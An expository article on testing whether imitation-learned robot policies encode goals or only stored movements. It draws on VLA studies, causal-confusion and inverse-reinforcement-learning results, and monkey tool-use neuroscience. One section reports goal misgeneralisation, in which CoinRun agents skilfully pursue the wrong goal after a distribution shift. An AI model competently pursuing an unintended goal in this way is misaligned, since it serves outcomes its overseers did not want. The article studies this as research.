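# Detecting whether a learned policy represents goals or only motor patterns

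## What it means to represent a goal

In imitation learning, people steer a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to produce the same movements. The trained network may encode what those people were trying to achieve, or it may only reproduce movements that worked in the training scenes, and its behaviour doesn't show which until something in the scene changes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a robot arm that reliably puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket, but sets the can down on the floor when someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left. A network that had encoded the goal of getting the soup into the basket should have adjusted to the move. This one seems to have encoded something closer to releasing the can at a particular place, though a single miss cannot prove it, since a robot with the right goal can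 also misjudge a distance.

### Policies and demonstrations

In robotics, a *policy* is a learned function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the recorded behaviour of a person or system, called the *demonstrator*. The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*, in which the policy predicts what the demonstrator did at each recorded moment from what the demonstrator observed. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded actions, but nothing in this procedure specifies what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

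As the network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A goal that varies between tasks has to appear somewhere in them. The moved basket is a small example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it is now used in.

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations. *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes the resulting policy as taking in camera images, the state of the robot's body and a written instruction, and producing a short sequence of upcoming movements. The robot may carry out only the first few before the policy computes a new sequence. One VLA, π0.5, appears often in this literature. Developers still widely build on it more than a year after its release, according to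 *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a team's account of its entry in a robotics competition. π0.5 has a large vision-language part that processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller *action expert* that generates the movement commands from what the first part supplies.

Knowing which part of a VLA holds some information is not enough to establish whether that information is a goal. Grant and colleagues describe the vision-language part, roughly, as holding goals and the action expert as holding movements, but *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) complicates that division. Its experiments copied activations between runs of three VLAs to see how the arm's path changed. In the early and middle layers of the vision-language part, the activations at the word for the target determined which object the arm went for. Later layers carried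 that object's location, and the action expert drew mostly on a narrow band of these layers. The target's location, which a stored movement needs as much as a goal does, is therefore already present before the action expert runs.

### The same result by different movements

Researchers studying animal movement met this problem long before roboticists did. The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run a maze without errors. A rat would gallop through on one trial and shuffle along on another, sniffing at the cover, and a rat with an injured cerebellum might roll. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) wrote that the animals kept to the correct path with "every variety of twist and posture", and that no single movement was characteristic of the habit. He had also seen animals perform a learned task with limbs that had been paralysed throughout training. He acknowledged,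 however, that long practice does produce stereotyped movements in certain acts of skill.

*Motor equivalence* is the ability to reach the same result with different movements or different *effectors*, the body parts or tools that carry out an action. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein observed that a person can draw a circle large or small, straight ahead or off to the side, on paper or on a blackboard, all about equally well, even though each version uses different muscles. *Aiming accuracy in preferred and non-preferred limbs* (Sherwood, 2014) quotes the passage in which he concluded that one "directional engram" lay behind every version, with size and position secondary. If the nervous system stored a circle as a list of muscle commands, a person would have to learn each version separately. It must therefore store something else and translate that into commands for whichever muscles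 draw the circle.

Textbooks usually illustrate this with one sentence handwritten in five ways: with the usual hand, with the wrist held rigid so that the arm does the work, with the other hand, with the pencil in the mouth, and with the foot. The five samples look like the work of one writer. In *Writing legibility of selected effectors*, Hughes, Beanland and colleagues (2020) traced the best-known set to a 1976 paper by Marc Raibert and found that one person had written all five samples. They then asked 31 people to write "Motor learning is fun" in all five ways and scored the legibility of the letters from 1 to 5. The average was 5.00 for the usual hand, 4.96 for the rigid wrist and 4.77 for the other hand, but only 3.61 for the mouth and 2.74 for the foot. Even these scores may be too high, because the scorers knew which sentence to expect.

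Simpler actions transfer better. In *Are reaching and grasping effector-independent?*, Liu, Caracoglia and colleagues (2022) had 14 people reach for and touch a block with their fingers or toes. The foot and hand took about the same time to reach top speed, and the foot was slower only in the final part of the movement, when people use feedback to correct it. Sherwood's review also found strong support for motor equivalence in simple aiming and mixed support in throwing.

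This is good evidence for a code above the level of muscles, but it does not show that a goal is represented. A letter written with the foot keeps its shape, which is the path of the pen. Someone could pass the handwriting test by storing only that path, without representing why anyone would want to write the word.

### What a policy might encode

Neuroscientists often distinguish three levels at which an action can be represented, which *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* (2026) credits to Hamilton and Grafton: the muscles that contract, the movement in space and time, and the intended outcome. Finer levels are more useful for robot policies, because the most common confusions involve distinctions that these three levels miss. The soup task gives an example of each finer level.

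| What the policy encodes | In the soup task | A change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | The sequence of angles through which the joints turned | An arm with longer segments |
| Path of the hand | The curve that the gripper traced | An obstacle on the curve |
| Absolute coordinates | The points where the gripper closed and opened | A basket moved five centimetres |
| Whatever object occupies a familiar place | The thing standing about where the can used to stand | A can and a milk carton that trade places |
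| The named object | The soup can, wherever it stands | A can that is already in the basket |
| The outcome the demonstrator wanted | Soup in the basket | None of the above |

All of these codes produce the same movements in the demonstrations, so a good fit to the training data cannot show which one the policy learned. The can on the floor narrows the options slightly, to joint commands, a hand path or absolute coordinates. Each of these counts here as a *motor pattern*, a stored movement or path that the policy reproduces without reference to the outcome it once served. A policy that tracks whatever stands in a familiar place is harder to detect, because it adjusts to small displacements and so looks purposeful. A policy that has learned only the named object looks even more purposeful, but it errs in unusual cases, for instance by lifting the can out of the basket in order to put it back.

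Goals can be described at increasingly abstract levels, with no fixed highest level. *The contribution of brain sub-cortical loops* separates the goal of an action, such as grasping an object, from the intention behind it, such as grasping it to eat. The demonstrator who put the soup in the basket may have wanted to clear the table or pack the shopping. Anyone who tests for a goal must specify the outcome beforehand, because evidence that a policy represents "soup in the basket" does not show that it represents "table cleared". A policy may also hold several of these codes at once and rely on different ones in different scenes.

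### Four conditions

A *goal representation*, then, is internal activity that stands for an outcome and steers the choice of movement. Four conditions turn this into something a researcher can check:

1. The activity stays the same across different movements that serve the same goal.
2. It differs when the same movement serves a different goal.
3. Changing it redirects the behaviour towards the other goal.
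4. All of this holds outside the training situations.

Constancy across movements is motor equivalence applied to the inside of the system, and it rules out motor patterns. But activity could also stay constant because it represents the colour of the table, or the fact that a trial is under way, so it must also differ when the goal does. *Grasping actions and social interaction* reviews experiments in which a monkey grasped a piece of food either to eat it or to put it in a container. During the grasp itself, which was the same in both cases, some neurons fired more strongly when the monkey was about to eat the food and others when it was about to place it. Neither the reach, the force of the grip nor the type of object accounted for the difference. The equivalent test for a robot would compare the same grasp of the soup can on the way to the basket and on the way to a shelf. Researchers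 cannot test this condition on a policy that only ever performs one task, because they have no second goal to compare.

Redirecting a policy's behavior is a stricter test of whether it represents a goal than disrupting that behavior. If a robot arm stalls when someone scrambles its activations, this shows only that the activations were needed for something. If they represent where the arm should put a can, then replacing them with the activations for the shelf should make the arm put the can on the shelf.

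A policy can meet the other three conditions without representing a goal, so the condition about new situations is necessary and not just a measure of performance. Suppose a policy has learned forty tasks as forty sets of stored paths, with an internal label that selects the set. The label stays the same across all the paths for one task, differs between tasks even where two paths begin identically, and makes the arm perform the other task when swapped. It passes every check in the training scenes. But if someone moves the basket, the label still selects a path to the basket's old position, because it identifies the task without representing the outcome.

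### Information that is present and information that matters

The usual way to look for a goal inside a policy is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a variable, such as which object the instruction named, from the policy's activations. If the probe is accurate on held-out data, the activations contain that information, but the policy may not use it.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), written about systems that infer the intentions of drones, makes the separation exact. Let O be what the system observes, φ(O) its internal activity and M the variable of interest. The activity *encodes* M if the mutual information I(φ(O); M), which measures how far knowing the one narrows down the other, exceeds some positive threshold. M is *decodable* if some readout from a chosen family recovers it with an average error below a chosen tolerance, so the verdict depends on the readout as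 well as on the system: a straight-line readout may miss what a more flexible one finds. Use concerns the output f(O). Suppose an experimenter sets M to one value and then to another, and for every pair of values

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)),

where "do" marks a value that someone has imposed. Then M makes no difference to what the system does, however easily a probe can read it. An example is easy to build. Let a network store the colour of the basket in one activation and multiply that activation by zero in the next layer. A probe on the earlier layer will report the colour perfectly, and the arm will never respond to it.

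Trained policies come close to this. *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) kept the camera image and the arm's position fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from a black bowl to a ramekin. It counted OpenVLA, the VLA being tested, as responsive if this altered its next movement more than 95 per cent of simple rewordings did. OpenVLA responded in 6.8 per cent of 600 cases, barely above the 5 per cent expected if changing the object had no more effect than rewording. Results were similar when the instruction identified the target by its position relative to another object, although in those cases a linear probe on OpenVLA's activations detected the change of target every time. Octo, a smaller policy, responded to 42.7 per cent of the changed names, so the size of the gap depends on the policy.

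A policy may use information in some situations and ignore it in others, so a claim that it uses the information is incomplete without a description of those situations. Grant and colleagues' probes could identify the kind of instruction a policy had received with over 99 per cent accuracy, yet π0.5 did a task it had been told not to do in 29 of 30 trials. In a set of scenes where the picture alone did not reveal the task, however, an empty instruction cut the same policy's success from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent.

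These experiments changed the instruction, which shows whether the instruction matters but not which activations carry its influence. Testing the condition about redirection requires changing the activations themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information inside the network and checking that later computation changes as expected. A common method is *activation patching*, which replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another.

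Philosophers disagree about whether a system must use information in order to represent it. One of Harding's criteria for representation in language models is that the system uses the information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the notion less general and less explanatory. The objection may hold for representations of colour or grammatical number, but it is weaker for goals, because a representation of a goal that doesn't guide behaviour only describes the goal.

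### Goals and planning

Writers on AI safety often mean something more demanding. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as *planning towards internally represented goals* when it regularly chooses its behaviour by predicting what will bring about certain favoured outcomes. The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models: one estimates the present state, one predicts how an action will change that state, and one assigns a reward to the result. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores them and refines its plan. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of some outcome, that is the goal, and a researcher knows where to look for it. A behaviour-cloned robot policy has no component labelled as a reward model. The paper allows that a single network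 could plan in this way implicitly, and leaves open how far existing networks do.

The four conditions don't require prediction. A policy could represent "basket" in its activations and steer the gripper, moment by moment, towards wherever the basket appears. It might meet all four conditions without comparing two futures, and it would not be planning in the sense of Ngo and colleagues. Conversely, a planner whose reward model gives its highest score to the spot where the basket stood in training plans competently, but towards an outcome nobody wanted.

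If a robot arm drops a can on the floor where the basket used to be, a single observation doesn't show why it failed. Ngo and colleagues distinguish a policy that becomes incompetent after a distribution shift from one that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Their example of the second is an agent that had to collect keys to open boxes. It was trained with more boxes than keys, and when keys outnumbered boxes, it kept skilfully collecting keys it couldn't use. The arm has become incompetent if it is replaying a stored path even though the basket has moved. If it works to bring the can to that exact spot, going around obstacles and trying again after a fumbled grasp, it has a goal, though not the demonstrator's.

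## Why demonstrations cannot show which was learned

Policies that fit the same demonstrations equally well can act quite differently anywhere else. An invented example with simple numbers shows how differently.

### A mug that never moves

A robot arm moves flat across a table. Its two segments are each 30 cm long, and its shoulder is at (0, 0). In every demonstration, a mug stands at (30, 30), in centimetres, and the arm starts straight, with its hand at (0, 60). The demonstrator turns the shoulder 90 degrees clockwise and bends the elbow 90 degrees counterclockwise, which brings the hand to the mug by the same path each time.

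At least three policies could reproduce the demonstrations. A *joint replayer* repeats a stored sequence of joint turns. A *coordinate seeker* tracks its hand and steers it to the point (30, 30). A *mug seeker* finds the mug in the camera image and steers the hand there. If both seekers have also learned the shape of the demonstrator's path, all three policies predict every recorded action exactly, so their training error is zero. Their error on held-out demonstrations is also zero, because the mug is in the same place in those too.

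Now someone moves the mug 15 cm to the right, to (45, 30). The joint replayer and the coordinate seeker both bring the hand to (30, 30) and miss by 15 cm, while the mug seeker reaches the mug. To tell the joint replayer from the coordinate seeker, we have to change the arm. If the forearm is 6 cm longer, the joint replayer's stored turns carry the hand to (30, 36), but the coordinate seeker corrects for the new length and still reaches (30, 30). The table gives the distance between hand and mug at the end of each reach.

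| Change | Joint replayer | Coordinate seeker | Mug seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Mug 15 cm to the right | 15 cm | 15 cm | 0 cm |
| Forearm 6 cm longer | 6 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Both | 16.2 cm | 15 cm | 0 cm |

Real demonstrations vary, but variation helps only where it makes the candidate policies disagree. If the arm starts from many postures, the joint replayer fits the data worse than the other two. The coordinate seeker and the mug seeker fit equally well until the mug moves, however many postures there are. Even then, something else may move with it. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot could learn to infer the cup's position from the bowl's, and it would then pass any test in which someone moved the two together.

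A real policy can also respond to an object's position while only replaying recorded movements. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They used a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. They scored each new movement by its closeness to the recorded ones, where 1 meant an exact repeat and 0.5 a path halfway between the two nearest recordings. The scores stayed close to 1. When the cup was between training positions, the policy repeated a movement recorded for one of the neighbouring positions. It repeated a recorded movement even when the camera image was a photograph of a cat or a dog. A casual observer who saw the arm go left for a cup on the left and right for a cup on the right might have concluded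 that it was seeking the cup. He, Liu and colleagues think that much larger datasets may produce real generalisation, so their result applies to policies trained on few demonstrations.

### Looking up a movement from the instruction

The instruction gives a VLA another way to retrieve a stored movement. Training doesn't prevent this, for reasons that depend on how VLAs generate movements. The VLAs π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 use *flow matching*, which turns random numbers into a movement by shifting them in a learned direction.

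Training takes a demonstrated trajectory *a* and a set of random numbers *a*₀ of the same size, picks a time *t* between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*a*₀ + *t a*.

The network receives the blend, the time *t*, the observation *s* and the instruction ℓ. It learns to predict *a* − *a*₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated trajectory, and the loss is the average squared error of this prediction. When the robot is running, there is no demonstrated trajectory, so the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until *t* reaches 1.

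Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the trajectory is a single number, the hand's final position along the table's edge. In the mug demonstrations this is always 30. If the noise is −2 and *t* is 0.25, the blend is 6 and the right answer is 32. Rearranging the formula for the blend gives the right answer in general:

*a* − *a*₀ = (*a* − *a*ₜ)/(1 − *t*).

Since *a* is always 30, a network reaches zero loss by computing (30 − *a*ₜ)/(1 − *t*), which does not include the camera image. A network that gets the 30 from the image therefore has the same loss as one that retrieves it whenever the instruction is "pick up the mug".

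Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, state this for policies with many tasks. Their idealised *grounded* policy works out what the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), finds it in the scene, and acts on the result:

π_ground(*a* | *s*, ℓ) = π(*a* | g(*s*, r(ℓ))).

Their idealised *lookup* policy finds the demonstrated instruction most similar to the current one, k(ℓ), and produces the movement that went with it:

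π_lookup(*a* | *s*, ℓ) = π(*a* | k(ℓ)).

Whether demonstrations can distinguish a learned goal from a learned motor pattern depends partly on the *conditional entropy* H(T | x), the uncertainty about the task T that remains once a cue x is known. With ten equally common tasks, the uncertainty before any cue is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. If each instruction belongs to only one task, knowing the instruction reduces this to zero. Chen and colleagues worked mainly with LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in four groups. In LIBERO, H(T | ℓ) is close to zero, where ℓ is the instruction. In three of the groups, H(T | *s*) is also close to zero, where *s* is the scene, because each task has its own arrangement of objects. Demonstrations of the same task also follow similar paths.

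Under a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction is the average of the right answers given everything the network receives. If the instruction already settles the trajectory, adding the scene hardly changes that average:

E[*a* − *a*₀ | *a*ₜ, *t*, *s*, ℓ] ≈ E[*a* − *a*₀ | *a*ₜ, *t*, k(ℓ)].

The left side is what an ideal learner with access to the scene would predict, and the right side is what the lookup policy predicts. The same gap exists for any loss, including flow matching, that only compares predicted actions with recorded ones.

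A lookup fits the data, but it doesn't follow that training produces one. Pretraining, network design and the course of optimisation all affect what a policy learns, and real policies fall between the two ideals. In one set of trials, π0.5 followed a target that had moved 10 cm but usually went for the wrong object when two objects had swapped places.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not break the tie. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, put this in terms of information. Let *d* be the decision the policy has to make, *e* the evidence that ought to settle it, and *c* a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in training but not after a distribution shift. Then

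I(*d*; *e* | *c*) = I(*d*; *e*) − R,

where R is the information about the decision that the shortcut duplicates. The left side is what the evidence adds for a policy that already uses the shortcut. It vanishes if the shortcut duplicates everything, as when each object has its own fixed place and the instruction names the object. It also vanishes if the decision never varies, as with a single mug that never moves. Extra copies of such data change neither case. When the team increased a robot's training set from 125 to 1,000 demonstrations of placing objects in containers, its success rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The share of trials in which a distractor near the wrist camera drew the arm away fell only from 74 to 66 per cent, and the robot still lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing in 80 per cent of trials, down from 86.

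### Two earlier discoveries

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described the problem before VLAs existed, using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can fit the recordings well by predicting braking from the light, without ever learning to look for pedestrians. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so it cannot prompt the braking. A policy that cannot see the dashboard has to use the road, and drives better.

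"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" shows that adding the previous action to a policy's input made it perform worse in several standard control tasks, including the video game Pong. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better than the ordinary policy but played worse. The paper also cites earlier driving experiments by Wang and others in a realistic video game. There, a policy that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99) but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. A good score on held-out demonstrations can therefore be misleading, because the shortcut that makes the policy drive worse also improves its score.

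De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem through intervention. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then found the right subset either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed the special case in which a policy repeats its own last action, and presented a way to reduce this repetition without running the policy during training. Neither method solved the general problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each instance has so far needed either its own fix or the general but laborious one of going back to the expert, and no fix has been shown to work on another instance.

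A similar ambiguity appeared in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from reward instead of demonstrations. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, but always put it at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this combination of intact skill and a wrong goal *goal misgeneralisation*. The agents learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, because going right and going for the coin earned the same amount in the training levels.

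Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. Even a little variation in the coin's position can therefore help a lot, whereas the obstacles in the original training levels varied widely without helping.

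Knowing that an agent learned the wrong goal does not tell us which goal it learned. The coin had always been beside a wall in training, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to move right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one system, trained on the same levels, had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. We also cannot tell from the agent's path whether its activations nonetheless contain the coin's position.

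The paper also describes a way to calculate the probability that a policy is pursuing any goal. The method compares how probable the behaviour is for an agent seeking one of a list of goals with how probable it is for an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised a single path and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.067. The first policy corresponds closely to the coordinate seeker, and the second to the joint replayer. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to draw up a sensible list of goals for a robot.

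### What the demonstrator wanted

The mug example relied on the assumption that the demonstrator wanted the mug, but the demonstrations do not establish that either. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to recover a demonstrator's goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy would be optimal, and this set is large. It always includes a reward of zero for everything, because all behaviour is then equally good. The paper suggests choosing the reward function that most clearly favours the observed policy over its alternatives. This eliminates the zero reward, but it cannot separate "hand at the mug" from "hand at (30, 30)" when both give every reach the same score.

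Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes nothing about what is best. A less obvious case is to pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation and define

r′(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − βE[Φ(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next situation and β is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Summed over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the value at the start, which the demonstrator cannot influence. The two rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that expert behaviour in one environment identifies a reward only up to such a Φ, however much data there is. Trouble starts when the environment changes, because the expected next situation changes with it and the terms no longer cancel. A reward recovered in one setting can then recommend the wrong action in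 another.

Demonstrations in more than one environment narrow the possibilities. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note that two environments can be enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Their method chooses the environments in which to ask for demonstrations, and it learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations. The guarantees assume that the demonstrator acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has. If those features don't include "distance from hand to mug", for example, demonstrations in more environments will not add it.

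Dropping the assumption about the demonstrator's competence makes matters much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy, p(R) = π. An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward whatever, some planner connects them. The proof is one line long: take the planner that outputs π regardless of the reward. Three decompositions of the mug demonstrations make the point:

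- The demonstrator wants nothing, and the planner always produces this reach.
- The demonstrator values each of these particular movements for its own sake, and the planner always picks the action with the most immediate reward.
- The demonstrator *dislikes* each of these movements, and the planner always picks the worst action available.

All three fit the demonstrations perfectly, and watching the demonstrator in further environments does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours them, because each needs little more description than the policy itself, while a realistic account of human aims and biases needs a good deal more. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since it depends on choosing a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. They conclude that an observer has to add *normative assumptions* about what people want or how rational they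 are, which cannot come from observation alone.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that inferences that assume a perfectly optimal demonstrator are not robust to any error in that assumption, while those that assume a *noisily rational* one, who chooses better actions more often but not always, are robust to many kinds of error. For robot demonstrations, a mild assumption is usually enough, because somebody told the operator what to do and kept the recordings that succeeded. We have no such background for a learned policy. The wanting-nothing decomposition fairly describes the joint replayer, and anyone who infers a policy's goal from its errors needs separate evidence of what the policy is able to do.

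### Retraining as a test of the diagnosis

If the tie arises because each instruction always went with the same movement, then demonstrations in which one instruction requires different movements should break it. Suppose the instruction is always the same, but the mug stands at 30 cm in half of the demonstrations and at 45 cm in the other half. When *t* is 0, the blend is pure noise, so the lookup policy can do no better than aim for the average, 37.5 cm, and it misses by 7.5 cm every time. The mug seeker's error is still zero. Even if the lookup policy learned both movements perfectly, its random starting noise would determine which one it made when running.

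Chen and colleagues built training data on this principle and named the method *Equivariant Counterfactual Training* (ECT). Each demonstration has a counterpart with the same instruction, a different scene and a different correct movement. Training can either sample the enlarged set at random or put both members of a pair into the same update and add their ordinary losses.

The team tested the policies on a real robot arm with four objects and a box, instructing it to pick up a named object and put it in the box. Every policy started from π0.5 and trained on 400 demonstrations. The standard policy's demonstrations all came from one layout, while those for the ECT policies came from four: the original and versions mirrored front to back, left to right, and both ways. The team then moved the objects and the box to positions that appeared in none of the layouts.

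| Training | Original layout | Unseen positions |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts, drawn at random | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, trained in pairs | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The number of demonstrations was the same, so quantity cannot explain the improvement. Nearly all of it came from the layouts, and the further step from 30 to 35 is small enough to be chance. Increasing the single-layout demonstrations from 100 to 400 had also made almost no difference, raising successes at new positions from 1 in 50 trials to 3 in 50. Reinforcement learning did not make up for the missing variety either. In simulation, the standard policy was trained further with rewards for success in the usual scenes, but when the correct action changed, its results stayed within four points of what they had been before.

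A failed attempt is some of the best evidence for the diagnosis. For one group of simulated tasks, the team mirrored each scene from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the camera image. Success in the ordinary scenes fell from 94 to 24 per cent because the instruction no longer determined the movement and the image did not make clear which movement was right. Mirroring from left to right, which visibly moves the landmarks, kept ordinary success at 93 per cent, and adding a sideways or forward shift to the front-to-back version brought it to 97. Making scenes easy to tell apart was not enough, however, as no policy in these small runs succeeded more than 12 per cent of the time when objects traded places. Only larger runs, which trained on all four groups of tasks together, showed a clear gain on this test, from 38 to 71 per cent.

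The retrained policies also improved selectively. In another group of simulated tasks, the training instructions always named the same black bowl, so a policy could learn the tasks without using the object's name. When the instruction gave a new destination, the official π0.5 policy still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 trials, while the ECT policy did so in only 3. But when the instruction named a different object, both policies usually still picked up the bowl.

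These results are strong evidence that narrow demonstrations helped cause the failures, and that the retrained robot's reach depended on where objects were, including in positions not in its training data. They are weaker evidence about what the original policy had learned, because retraining produces a different network. Broader data would have helped whether the original policy was retrieving a path from the instruction, steering to fixed coordinates, or tracking whatever object was in a familiar place.

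It is also unclear what the *successful* policy represents. It may represent the outcome, with the can in the box, or only the current position of the named object. It may even hold a larger collection of movements, selected by the instruction and scene together and adjusted by sight. Varied training data does not guarantee a different kind of representation, since the cup-grasping policy of He and colleagues trained on 30 positions and still repeated stored movements. Chen and colleagues tested their real-robot policies by replacing the stored result of reading the instruction. This redirected the predicted movement about three-quarters of the time both with and without ECT, even though the robot's success at new positions was more than ten times higher with ECT.

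## Tasks that separate the goal from the movement

When a monkey closes its fingers on a piece of food, a neuron may fire because the monkey is taking the food or because its fingers are closing. More recordings of the same grasp can't show which, because the two always happen together. The same problem arises with a robot that reaches for a mug that never moves. Neuroscientists have dealt with it by building tasks in which one happens without the other.

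### Crossing goals with movements

In the basic design, the experimenter changes the movement while keeping the goal fixed, then changes the goal while keeping the movement fixed. This tests the first two conditions for a goal representation in a single experiment, namely that it stays the same across movements and differs between goals.

Pliers can be used to separate the goal from the movement. On normal pliers, the tips close when the hand closes. On *reverse pliers*, the tips close when the hand opens and open when the hand closes. A monkey that can use both tools will produce all four combinations of hand movement and outcome. The table shows how an ideal *goal cell*, which fires for taking food, and an ideal *movement cell*, which fires for closing the hand, should behave.

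| | The monkey takes the food | The monkey releases the food |
|---|---|---|
| **The hand closes** | Normal pliers: both cells fire | Reverse pliers: only the movement cell fires |
| **The hand opens** | Reverse pliers: only the goal cell fires | Normal pliers: neither cell fires |

With normal pliers alone, the experimenter sees only the top left and bottom right, where the two cells behave identically.

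Real neurons are rarely so clean, but a little algebra helps to sort them. Let *N* be a neuron's firing rate while the monkey takes food with normal pliers, minus its rate while the monkey releases it. Let *R* be the same difference for reverse pliers. If the goal adds an amount *G* to the firing rate and closing the hand adds an amount *M*, then

*N* = *G* + *M* and *R* = *G* − *M*,

because taking food means closing the hand with one tool and opening it with the other. It follows that

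*G* = (*N* + *R*)/2 and *M* = (*N* − *R*)/2.

A neuron with *N* = 20 and *R* = 16 spikes per second has a goal effect of 18 and a movement effect of 2. If *R* is −16 instead, the goal effect is 2 and the movement effect is 18. A neuron with *N* = 20 and *R* = 0 has a value of 10 for each, but it may fire only when a closing hand takes food, and then it cannot be used to recognise the same goal reached by another movement. A positive *G* is therefore not enough to identify a goal cell, which should have an *N* and an *R* of the same sign and similar size. The same calculation works for any activation in a policy.

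### Pliers that grasp when the hand opens

Umiltà, Escola and colleagues (2008), in *When Pliers Become Fingers in the Monkey Motor System*, trained monkeys to pick up food with both tools and recorded single neurons in the primary motor cortex (F1) and in F5, a part of the premotor cortex, which lies in front of F1 and sends signals to it. According to *Grasping actions and social interaction*, F1 is the only cortical area with direct connections to the spinal neurons that drive the muscles.

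In F5, neurons fired at the same stage of the grasp with both tools. A neuron that fired as the hand closed on normal pliers fired as the hand opened on reverse pliers, since that was when the tips took hold of the food. Some neurons in F1 behaved the same way, but others fired according to the hand's movement. For example, a neuron that fired when the hand opened did so with both tools, even though opening the hand released the food with normal pliers and seized it with reverse pliers.

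The F1 neurons that followed the hand confirm that the tools required opposite hand movements and that the recordings could detect neurons that follow movement. A test on a policy needs a similar check. If none of the policy's activations follow the movement, not even those closest to the output, the experimenter probably failed to change the movement.

The robot equivalent of reverse pliers is a gripper with its command inverted, so that the value that used to close the jaws now opens them. The monkeys had practised with both tools, so the policy would also need demonstrations with both versions of the gripper, and a visible mark to tell them apart. A policy trained without the inverted gripper would drop objects whether it represented goals or only motor patterns.

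### The working tip

With both kinds of pliers, the tips close to grasp food. The experiment separated the goal from the movement of the hand but not from the movement of the tips, so the columns of the crossed table could just as well be labeled "tips close" and "tips open".

Arbib, Bonaiuto and colleagues (2009) base an objection on this in *Tool use and the distalization of the end-effector*. In engineering, an *end-effector* is the part of an arm that does the work, such as a gripper. They argue that when someone uses a tool, the brain shifts the end-effector from the hand to the tool. F5 neurons might then track the end-effector's motion in external coordinates without representing the goal. The hypothesis can also account for neurons that respond more to one grip than another, because a hand offers several end-effectors: the pads of the thumb and index finger in a pinch, or the palm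 and inner surfaces of the fingers in a firmer grasp. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar shift of control from the hand to the part of the tool that makes contact.

Some neurons distinguished grasping food to eat it from grasping food to put it in a container. A pure tip code cannot explain this, because the fingertips moved in the same way in both cases. But those neurons responded to what the monkey would do next, and many other grasping neurons may not.

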